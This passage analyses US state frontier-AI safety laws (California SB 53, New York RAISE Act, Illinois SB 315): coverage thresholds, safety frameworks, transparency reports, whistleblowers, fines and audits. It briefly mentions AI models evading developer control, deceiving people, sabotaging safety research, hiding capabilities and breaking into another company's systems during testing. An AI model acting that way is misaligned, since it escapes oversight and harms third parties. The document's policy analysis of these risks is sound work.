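AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations. Later training counts towards the total. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and improved with another 3 × 10^25 is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

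A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that first passes $500 million this year therefore takes on the heavier duties only next January.

| Duty or liability | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | no | yes |
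| Publish a transparency report with each new model | basic facts | basic facts and risk summaries |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | no | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | yes | yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | yes | yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | yes | yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | no | yes |
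| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | no | yes |

SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers, but its penalty section covers only large ones. If a smaller developer did not publish its transparency report, the state would need another law to fine it.

In autumn 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside analysts who thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold. That number should grow as developers use more computation, but the threshold may also become less useful. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold would miss powerful models trained with less computation and still cover older, inefficient ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can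 verify which developers are covered. They often can't, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish how much computation it used.

### What counts as catastrophic

The framework and risk summaries concern only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

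- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from the federal government's lawful activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

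The details narrow the definition considerably. If a model stole $200 million from each of ten banks in ten unrelated attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would pass the threshold. If human hackers directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would seem to fall outside the second category, however much damage it did. The EU's Code of Practice covers large-scale cyberattacks whether or not people direct them. It also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

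### The ten topics of a frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those tests;
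4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
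9. making sure, through internal governance, that its staff carry out these procedures;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The list is broad, and the fourth, seventh and tenth topics concern models that the public may never see. But according to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. On that reading, a developer could address the fifth topic by writing that it uses no outside evaluators. That answer would at least be public, and customers or journalists could ask why it uses none.

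The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Most of the required information is what an ordinary product page would include. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

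Large frontier developers have to add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps they took to follow their framework.

Developers can include the required information in a system card, so a company that already publishes detailed system cards may have to add very little. The report doesn't have to mention the model's training data, size or use of computing power. It is much less detailed than the confidential model report under the EU's Code of Practice, but anyone can read it.

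The developer has some control over when it owes a transparency report. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, not counting outside evaluators, so a company owes no report on a model it keeps for its own staff, as Anthropic did with Model 2. The developer's own framework also sets out how it decides whether a change to a model is substantial, so a company could set a high threshold and release several improved versions under one report.

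The most basic violation is releasing a model without any report. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* says that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, thinks SpaceXAI may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency reports. This kind of allegation is easier to check than most, because anyone can look for the report on the company's website.

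### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large frontier developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and explains to the office in writing.

This is one of the few provisions anywhere that covers models a company has no plans to release, but few people can see the information. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers can't request them. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports, but the law requires no such report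 about internal use.

If Anthropic had done only what SB 53 requires, the office might have received a summary of the risks from Model 2, but the public would have learned nothing.

Reason Foundation worries that the summaries will become a formality, with companies filing every quarter even when nothing has changed. The flexible schedule should reduce unnecessary filings. The foundation also worries that the filings will achieve little unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns, which is harder to answer. The usefulness of a summary also depends on the quality of the assessment. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that hasn't assessed an internal model may have nothing to send, although it would then risk breaking whatever it promised under the tenth topic of its framework.

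### Redactions

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 requires developers to explain any redactions in the documents they publish. A note such as "we removed two paragraphs on how testers bypassed our filters, because they would help attackers" would tell readers roughly what they were missing. But the law doesn't require developers to send the full text to anyone, whereas signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office an unredacted framework. California's Attorney General would have to open an investigation and demand the document to find out whether a cut was justified.

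The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A developer with defence contracts could therefore be exempt from some of the law's requirements.

### Misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the documents that SB 53 requires, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview.

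A late amendment exempted statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This seems sensible because honest experts are often wrong about what a model can do. It also means the Attorney General will usually need internal documents to show what the company knew when it made the statement.

### Whistleblowers and the critics of their protection

An outsider can rarely tell whether a company has followed its own procedures, so the law depends heavily on employees to report problems. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem,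 but not reports to a newspaper.

Large frontier developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless.

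The critics object mainly to the definition of a covered employee, which includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes an engineer who trains models but has no safety role, and a contractor who works on the company's data, though either might notice that the company skipped a test. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards the critics wanted.

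The engineer has some legal protection, so "illusion" is too strong a word. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, and that law protects any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation of a statute. A large developer violates SB 53 whenever it fails to follow its framework, so the engineer could report the skipped test under the general law. The engineer would have less protection when reporting a danger that doesn't break any rule. The contractor is worse off, because legislators deliberately removed contractors from the bill and the remaining protections are for employees.

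### How a company's own promises become binding

Before SB 53, several developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily. Legislators acknowledged this in the law's findings but added that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and makes failure to comply punishable by a fine.

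Suppose a company's framework promises that, before each model is released, an outside team will test whether it can help with biological weapons. No statute requires this test, but if the company releases a model without it, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, and doing so doesn't require proof that the model was dangerous, that anyone was harmed, or that the test would have found anything.

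Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law lacks minimum safety requirements and argues that federal agencies should be able to set standards and enforce them. By contrast, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

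Bailey's argument is strong against rules that name particular tests. Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering increases in capability by August 2026, so a law that had listed them a year earlier would already be out of date. The argument is weaker against a general duty, such as taking reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, because that wouldn't need rewriting every time the tests changed. Without any minimum standard, a company that makes careful promises can break the law while a more reckless company complies because it promised very little.

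### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over a framework came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. In its system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". It added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

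According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the disputed clause in OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misbehavior by models with high cybersecurity risk, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had classified the model as High but did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

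OpenAI replied that a High rating in cybersecurity isn't enough to trigger the clause. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had included this explanation in the system card. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

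OpenAI therefore needs to be right about both what the clause means and how autonomous the model is. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the clause's wording didn't look ambiguous to him. To assess the model, OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group, while acknowledging that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a fair reason to doubt OpenAI's assessment, though a high rank doesn't prove that a model can work unsupervised for as long as OpenAI's definition requires.

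The timing of OpenAI's explanation could also matter to a court. OpenAI had to publish a revised framework with a justification within 30 days only if the system card changed the rule, rather than clarifying what the framework had always meant. The 30-day period also creates a loophole, because a developer could apparently change a rule, release a model under the new version, and publish the change almost a month later.

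Good faith would be a defence if OpenAI were accused of making a misleading statement, but SB 53 has no such defence for failing to comply with a framework. A company that honestly misread its own framework could still be liable, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not comment on investigations or confirm or deny that one existed. Attorney General Rob Bonta has not publicly announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

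A successful case could have given developers a reason to wait for definitive evidence before classifying a model as High, because OpenAI had applied that label as a precaution and the label exposed it to the allegation. The state could reduce this problem by treating precaution as a reason for a lower penalty, which the law's sliding scale allows.

### Do binding promises become vaguer?

Companies have a similar incentive to keep their frameworks vague. One company might promise that it "will not release a model above our cyber threshold until an outside team has confirmed that the safeguards work". Another might promise to "apply safeguards that we consider appropriate". Both promises cover the required topic, but the Attorney General could easily prove a breach only of the first, so a competent lawyer would advise a client to prefer the second.

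There is some evidence that companies weakened their safety commitments during this period. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their commitments to stop development when a model neared certain danger thresholds. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which companies do not keep such commitments when doing so would prevent them from releasing a model.

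Neither finding shows that SB 53 was the cause. A promise to pause is very hard to keep when competitors are releasing models every few weeks, and companies might have dropped it without any law. OpenAI's reading of its cybersecurity clause fits the theory better, because the company interpreted a promise more narrowly just after it became enforceable. But that interpretation is also clearer than the original text. Legal liability may lead companies to write precise conditions that they are sure they can meet, which would make frameworks both less demanding and easier to check.

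Disputes about thresholds can be as difficult as disputes about safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards before development can continue on a model that reaches its higher level, Critical. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one unreleased model looked "awfully like" it had met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. If he is right, SB 53 bound OpenAI to its framework's requirement for stronger safeguards before continuing development, even though the model was unreleased.

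Three things discourage vagueness. A framework has to describe the developer's approach to all ten topics, so the Attorney General could argue that a document full of generalities isn't "compliant". Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice also have to write detailed frameworks for the AI Office, although they could keep the details out of the public version. Finally, the 30-day rule creates a public record of revisions and the reasons for them. Researchers could compare successive versions and count how many firm promises became conditional, which would be much better evidence than the examples available so far.

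### A fine of less than one day's revenue

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest to which the penalty applies, this is 0.2% of revenue. The $10 million penalty in the earlier version of the bill would have been 2%. The EU can fine a company of that size about 15 times as much as California can for one violation.

The percentage shrinks as companies grow. An annual revenue of $300 billion would put the maximum at about 0.0003%, or under two minutes of revenue. If following the framework meant delaying a release by a week, even the smallest large developer could have about $9.6 million in revenue at stake, nearly ten times the fine. (This assumes that the delay would cost it a full week's revenue, which is an extreme case.)

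Penalties for several violations could add up, and Nolan writes that OpenAI might face millions of dollars in penalties over GPT-5.3-Codex. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company leaves a required report unpublished for 60 days, a court might count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or 60 violations, with a maximum of $60 million.

Fines of this size are unlikely to change the behavior of a frontier developer that considers only the money. The law's main deterrents are probably publicity and the chance that internal documents will come out in court. A judgment that it lied about safety may matter a good deal to a company that sells to banks and governments, but may matter less to one whose customers care mostly about price and performance.

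### Verification and enforcement so far

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a way to produce evidence. It argues that acting early risks locking in bad policies, while waiting risks serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know while legislators decide what to do next. Two of the report's writers now work for organizations close to the law, Michael Chen at California's Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at the AI developer Anthropic.

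Singer and his colleagues think California still has important choices to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also call for a stronger system of outside evaluation and for preparation in case AI fully automates AI research. Their case depends on the government being able to verify what companies tell it, but SB 53 gives it limited means to do so. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no power to test a model, inspect a company or demand the evidence behind a summary. Attorney General Bonta can seek penalties in court and subpoena documents for investigations, but he needs staff who can understand them. Reuters reported in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight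 unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was uncertain even though her committee had analysed the bill in detail and was still following the subject closely. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but legislators lack the access needed to check whether the company follows it.

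Bonta's most visible action concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which the emergency office had judged to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. He opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) says the suit alleges deceptive safety claims as well as public nuisance, a legal doctrine for conduct that harms the community as a whole.

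SB 53 leaves the state's other legal remedies intact, so a nuisance claim isn't limited by the law's definition of an incident or its $1 million penalty ceiling. The disclosures SB 53 requires could still help in such a case. If a company promises in its published framework to monitor internal tests closely, for instance, the state can compare that promise with the company's records.

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's process for updates is slow because the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which legislators must then enact. These recommendations also concern who the law covers, so they need not address weak penalties or vague frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked for a stronger law, a year after lobbying against SB 53.

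## New York's registration rule and Illinois's independent audits

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, including the ten topics that a safety framework must cover. New York's RAISE Act adds a public register of large frontier developers and an office that can write binding rules. Illinois's SB 315 also adds a register and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit, a requirement that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 before passing it.

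### How the RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, according to *New York Joins California*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, as another firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reports.

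The first text barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text drops this ban, so New York, like California, sets no safety standard that models must meet. Legislators also replaced the first text's "safety and security protocol" with California's framework and transparency report. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* sees many similarities between the protocol and the framework, but thinks the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and reducing risk. New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Any extra detail in New York's frameworks will have to come from the new office's rules.

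The amendments also changed which companies have the heaviest duties. An article in the National Law Review explains that the first text based this on how much a company had spent on computing, while the final text uses California's revenue test. The difference matters most for a company that builds a powerful model and doesn't release it. A start-up that had spent several hundred million dollars on training but sold almost nothing would have needed a safety protocol under the first text, but under the final text it needs no framework and doesn't have to register.

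Legislators also narrowed the list of reportable incidents. The first text included critical failures of a developer's technical controls if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. In the final text, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the original maximum fines as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which legislators cut to $1 million and $3 million.

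### What developers have to register

From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the Act. The section is online as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must give:

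- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices;
- its main owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving the state's questions.

A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50%, and most large ones have no such owner. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially or ownership of the model changes.

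None of this describes a model, but DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list will help outsiders tell which companies California's SB 53 covers, which is often unclear. A company that files as a large frontier developer acknowledges that it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which many developers have never said publicly. DIGIT can also require other information in the statement, such as the names of a company's frontier models and the computation used to train each, though the law wouldn't require it to publish the answers.

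A developer that doesn't file, or that files false information and doesn't correct it, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Staying off the register for a year would therefore cost $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The Act also allows other penalties. Registered companies have a reason to complain about absent ones, because they split the office's costs and pay more if a competitor doesn't register.

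DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have to register, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state's announcement names none. The Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) adds that New York can act against companies that miss the deadline, but that a spokesperson declined to give details. The published list will be the first good evidence of how many have complied.

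### DIGIT's power to make rules

DIGIT may adopt the rules it needs to implement the Act, according to IRMI. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so New York could respond faster if developers made their frameworks vaguer. DIGIT might, for instance, require each framework to name the developer's tests and the score at which a safeguard applies. A developer could object that such a rule adds to the Act instead of implementing it, and a court would have to decide.

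Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The California bill that Newsom vetoed included a kill switch requirement. A power to implement a disclosure law probably doesn't extend to requiring such safeguards, so she would likely need the legislature's help.

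The office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, when Hochul appointed Marc Gilman, formerly the chief lawyer at the company Theta Lake, as deputy director. A new research centre at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, will help the office. Chip Dispatch says the centre has $55 million in backing. According to 張, it is meant to bring together more than 80 researchers, evaluate advanced AI systems independently, and work with DIGIT on reviewing companies' frameworks. Its staff could therefore assess whether a framework is any good, which SB 53 requires no one to do. How much they learn will depend on the access developers give them.

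DIGIT shares enforcement with the state's Attorney General, Letitia James. She announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Because New York sets a higher fine for repeat violations, a company that committed three violations could owe up to $7 million there, compared with $3 million in California.

### Illinois's disclosure statement and later start

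The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. At the signing, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The statement must contain almost the same information as New York's and carries the same penalty of $1,000 a day, but developers must renew it every year. The agency must publish a list of developers that have filed. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

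| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | none | every two years | every year |
| Published list of large developers | no | yes | yes |
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | from January 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

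Illinois also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. Researchers could then compare many models' summaries automatically, if companies describe their tests in similar terms.

### The audit, step by step

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit has "no analog in California or New York law". The audit rules are in section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

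The developer must hire an auditor every year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. If a company's revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and the duty would begin that April.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

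The developer must then show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. The auditor can therefore read any redacted passages and judge whether the law allowed the developer to remove them. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can redact its framework without giving anyone the full text.

In return, the developer may impose security terms to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, forbid keeping or removing material, and require confidentiality. These terms are reasonable for a document that describes how testers got weapons advice out of a model. They could make an audit much harder if a developer applied them to thousands of pages of ordinary records, although the auditor could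 argue that the law guarantees the access an auditor needs.

The auditor's report must include:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation and any recommendations for complying better;
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for compliance and enough authority to ensure it;
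4. the names of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. The developer makes the redactions, under the same rules that apply to its other published documents. The law doesn't require the auditor to comment on them in the way METR did on Anthropic's redactions to its 2025 risk report.

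The emergency agency and the Attorney General also get only the redacted copy. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years, so the Attorney General could seek it in an investigation. If officials obtain an unredacted version, journalists can't get it through a public-records request.

The audit covers section 10, which sets the rules for frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk, redactions and misleading statements. Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and section 20 protects whistleblowers. An auditor would examine whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but doesn't have to certify that it reported every incident to the state. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

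### How a weak framework can pass

The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the model is safe.

Suppose an invented company, Fennimore AI, publishes a framework that covers all ten topics. The company promises to test each new model on biological weapons with 50 multiple-choice questions written by its own staff. If the model answers more than 48 correctly, the head of research will decide whether to add safeguards. Fennimore also states in the framework that it doesn't use outside evaluations.

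Fennimore's next model gets 47 questions right, and the company releases it without further safeguards. The auditor reads the test records, confirms the score, and finds that the transparency report summarises the test accurately. Fennimore has also sent the state its summaries on internal use. The auditor certifies that the company has substantially complied, and everything in the report is true. But a multiple-choice test may be a poor measure of whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work, and Fennimore set its threshold so high that almost no result would have led to action.

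A more careful competitor promises that two outside teams will each test its model for six weeks. One team stops after four weeks because the company wants to release sooner. The auditor would probably have to report a material deviation, so a reader who saw only the two summaries might conclude that the competitor's model was more dangerous.

The auditor can make recommendations, but the law requires only those that would improve compliance. Fennimore complied with its framework, even though its test is weak. Anyone can still see the problem by reading the framework, unless the company has redacted the details of the test.

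### The case for audits

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from relying solely on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. In California, a similar audit would help settle Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's doubts about compliance with SB 53. John Bailey argues in a report for AEI that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. That is hard to do if outsiders cannot see whether developers have kept those commitments.

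The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows what an audit might add. An auditor would have seen OpenAI's internal assessment of the model's autonomy and had to decide whether the company had broken its own framework. If the auditor decided it had, they would have had to explain the deviation and the company's reasons in the report. The auditor might have been wrong, but readers would have had a judgement from someone with access to the evidence.

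An audit also gives staff a reason to keep good records, because a company that can't show the auditor it ran a promised test has a problem even if it did run the test.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, which investigate and verify what companies report. The comparison works for access and record-keeping but not for the standard applied. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company didn't write, whereas an Illinois auditor checks a developer largely against its own framework. The public would therefore learn less from a clean AI audit than an investor learns from a clean financial audit.

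Audits could also give developers more reason to keep their frameworks vague. Rule-making power like New York's would help, because if a state set minimum contents for frameworks and also required audits, an auditor could no longer pass a company like Fennimore. New York currently has that power but doesn't require audits, and Illinois requires audits but sets no minimum standard for the tests.

### The shortage of auditors, their independence and the cost

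The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has established such standards for AI safety frameworks. Groups that evaluate frontier models understand the technology but may have no experience of formal compliance audits, while accounting firms have that experience but may not understand the technology.

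The shortage of auditors is serious but perhaps manageable. The European safety chapter's drafters expected it to bind only 5 to 15 companies, and the number of large frontier developers in Illinois may be similar. A few competent teams could audit them all, and they have until 2028 to prepare. With so few auditors, though, a developer may struggle to find one that has never worked for it or a close competitor.

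The objection that developers choose and pay their own auditors is harder to dismiss. The law bans payments that depend on results, so a company can't directly buy a particular conclusion, but it can hire a different auditor next year if it dislikes this year's report. An auditor with only ten possible clients therefore has a strong reason to avoid a reputation for severity. The law also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer, or clearly forbid the auditor from selling that developer other services. Illinois could reduce the problem by having the emergency agency choose each auditor and bill the developer, since the agency will already bill developers for the cost of running the law.

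*Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* (Reed, 2026) gives the critics' more general complaint in its headline. The audit requirement itself won't burden small start-ups, because it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, an invented figure, the smallest covered company would spend 0.4% of its revenue on it. That would be twice the $1 million maximum fine for skipping the first audit, so a company concerned only with money might prefer the fine. But the missing report would be easy to notice, and the maximum fine for a second violation is $3 million.

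Companies that operate nationally also face the cost of following several similar laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden describe an emerging patchwork of state rules in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). One framework could satisfy all three states, but a developer will have to file separate registrations and pay separate fees. Illinois will let developers comply through any future equivalent federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits.

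### What developers said

張 writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year and announced their support about a month after Hochul signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it was good for two large states to have similar laws. By then, legislators had agreed to bring New York's text closer to California's and cut the fines, so the companies supported a milder law than the one they had opposed.

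OpenAI has since endorsed the common elements of the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. These elements are mainly frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, so the endorsement doesn't necessarily commit OpenAI to audits in other states.

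Developers have been more cautious about outside checks that could stop a release. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically hold back a model that hadn't passed an independent safety test. Neither New York nor Illinois requires developers to hold back a model for that reason.

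## Unreleased models and the 2026 break-ins during testing

Most disclosure duties start when a developer releases a model, so a company that keeps a model for its own staff can avoid them. For example, no law required Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

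### When each duty starts

| Duty | When it starts | Does it cover a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | disputed |
| EU: assess risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | disputed: during development or at release | disputed |
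| EU: training-data summary, technical documentation, model report | when the model reaches the European market | no |
| California's AB 2013: training-data summary | when Californians can use the system | no |
| New York and Illinois: registration | before operating a frontier model in the state; in New York, before developing one | yes, but the filing need not describe it |
| State safety laws: framework | when the company becomes a large frontier developer (in Illinois, not before 2028) | yes, in general terms |
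| State safety laws: transparency report | when the developer deploys the model | no |
| State safety laws: summaries of internal-use risk | every three months or on another reasonable schedule | yes, confidentially |
| State safety laws: critical safety incidents | at any stage once the model counts as a frontier model | yes, confidentially |

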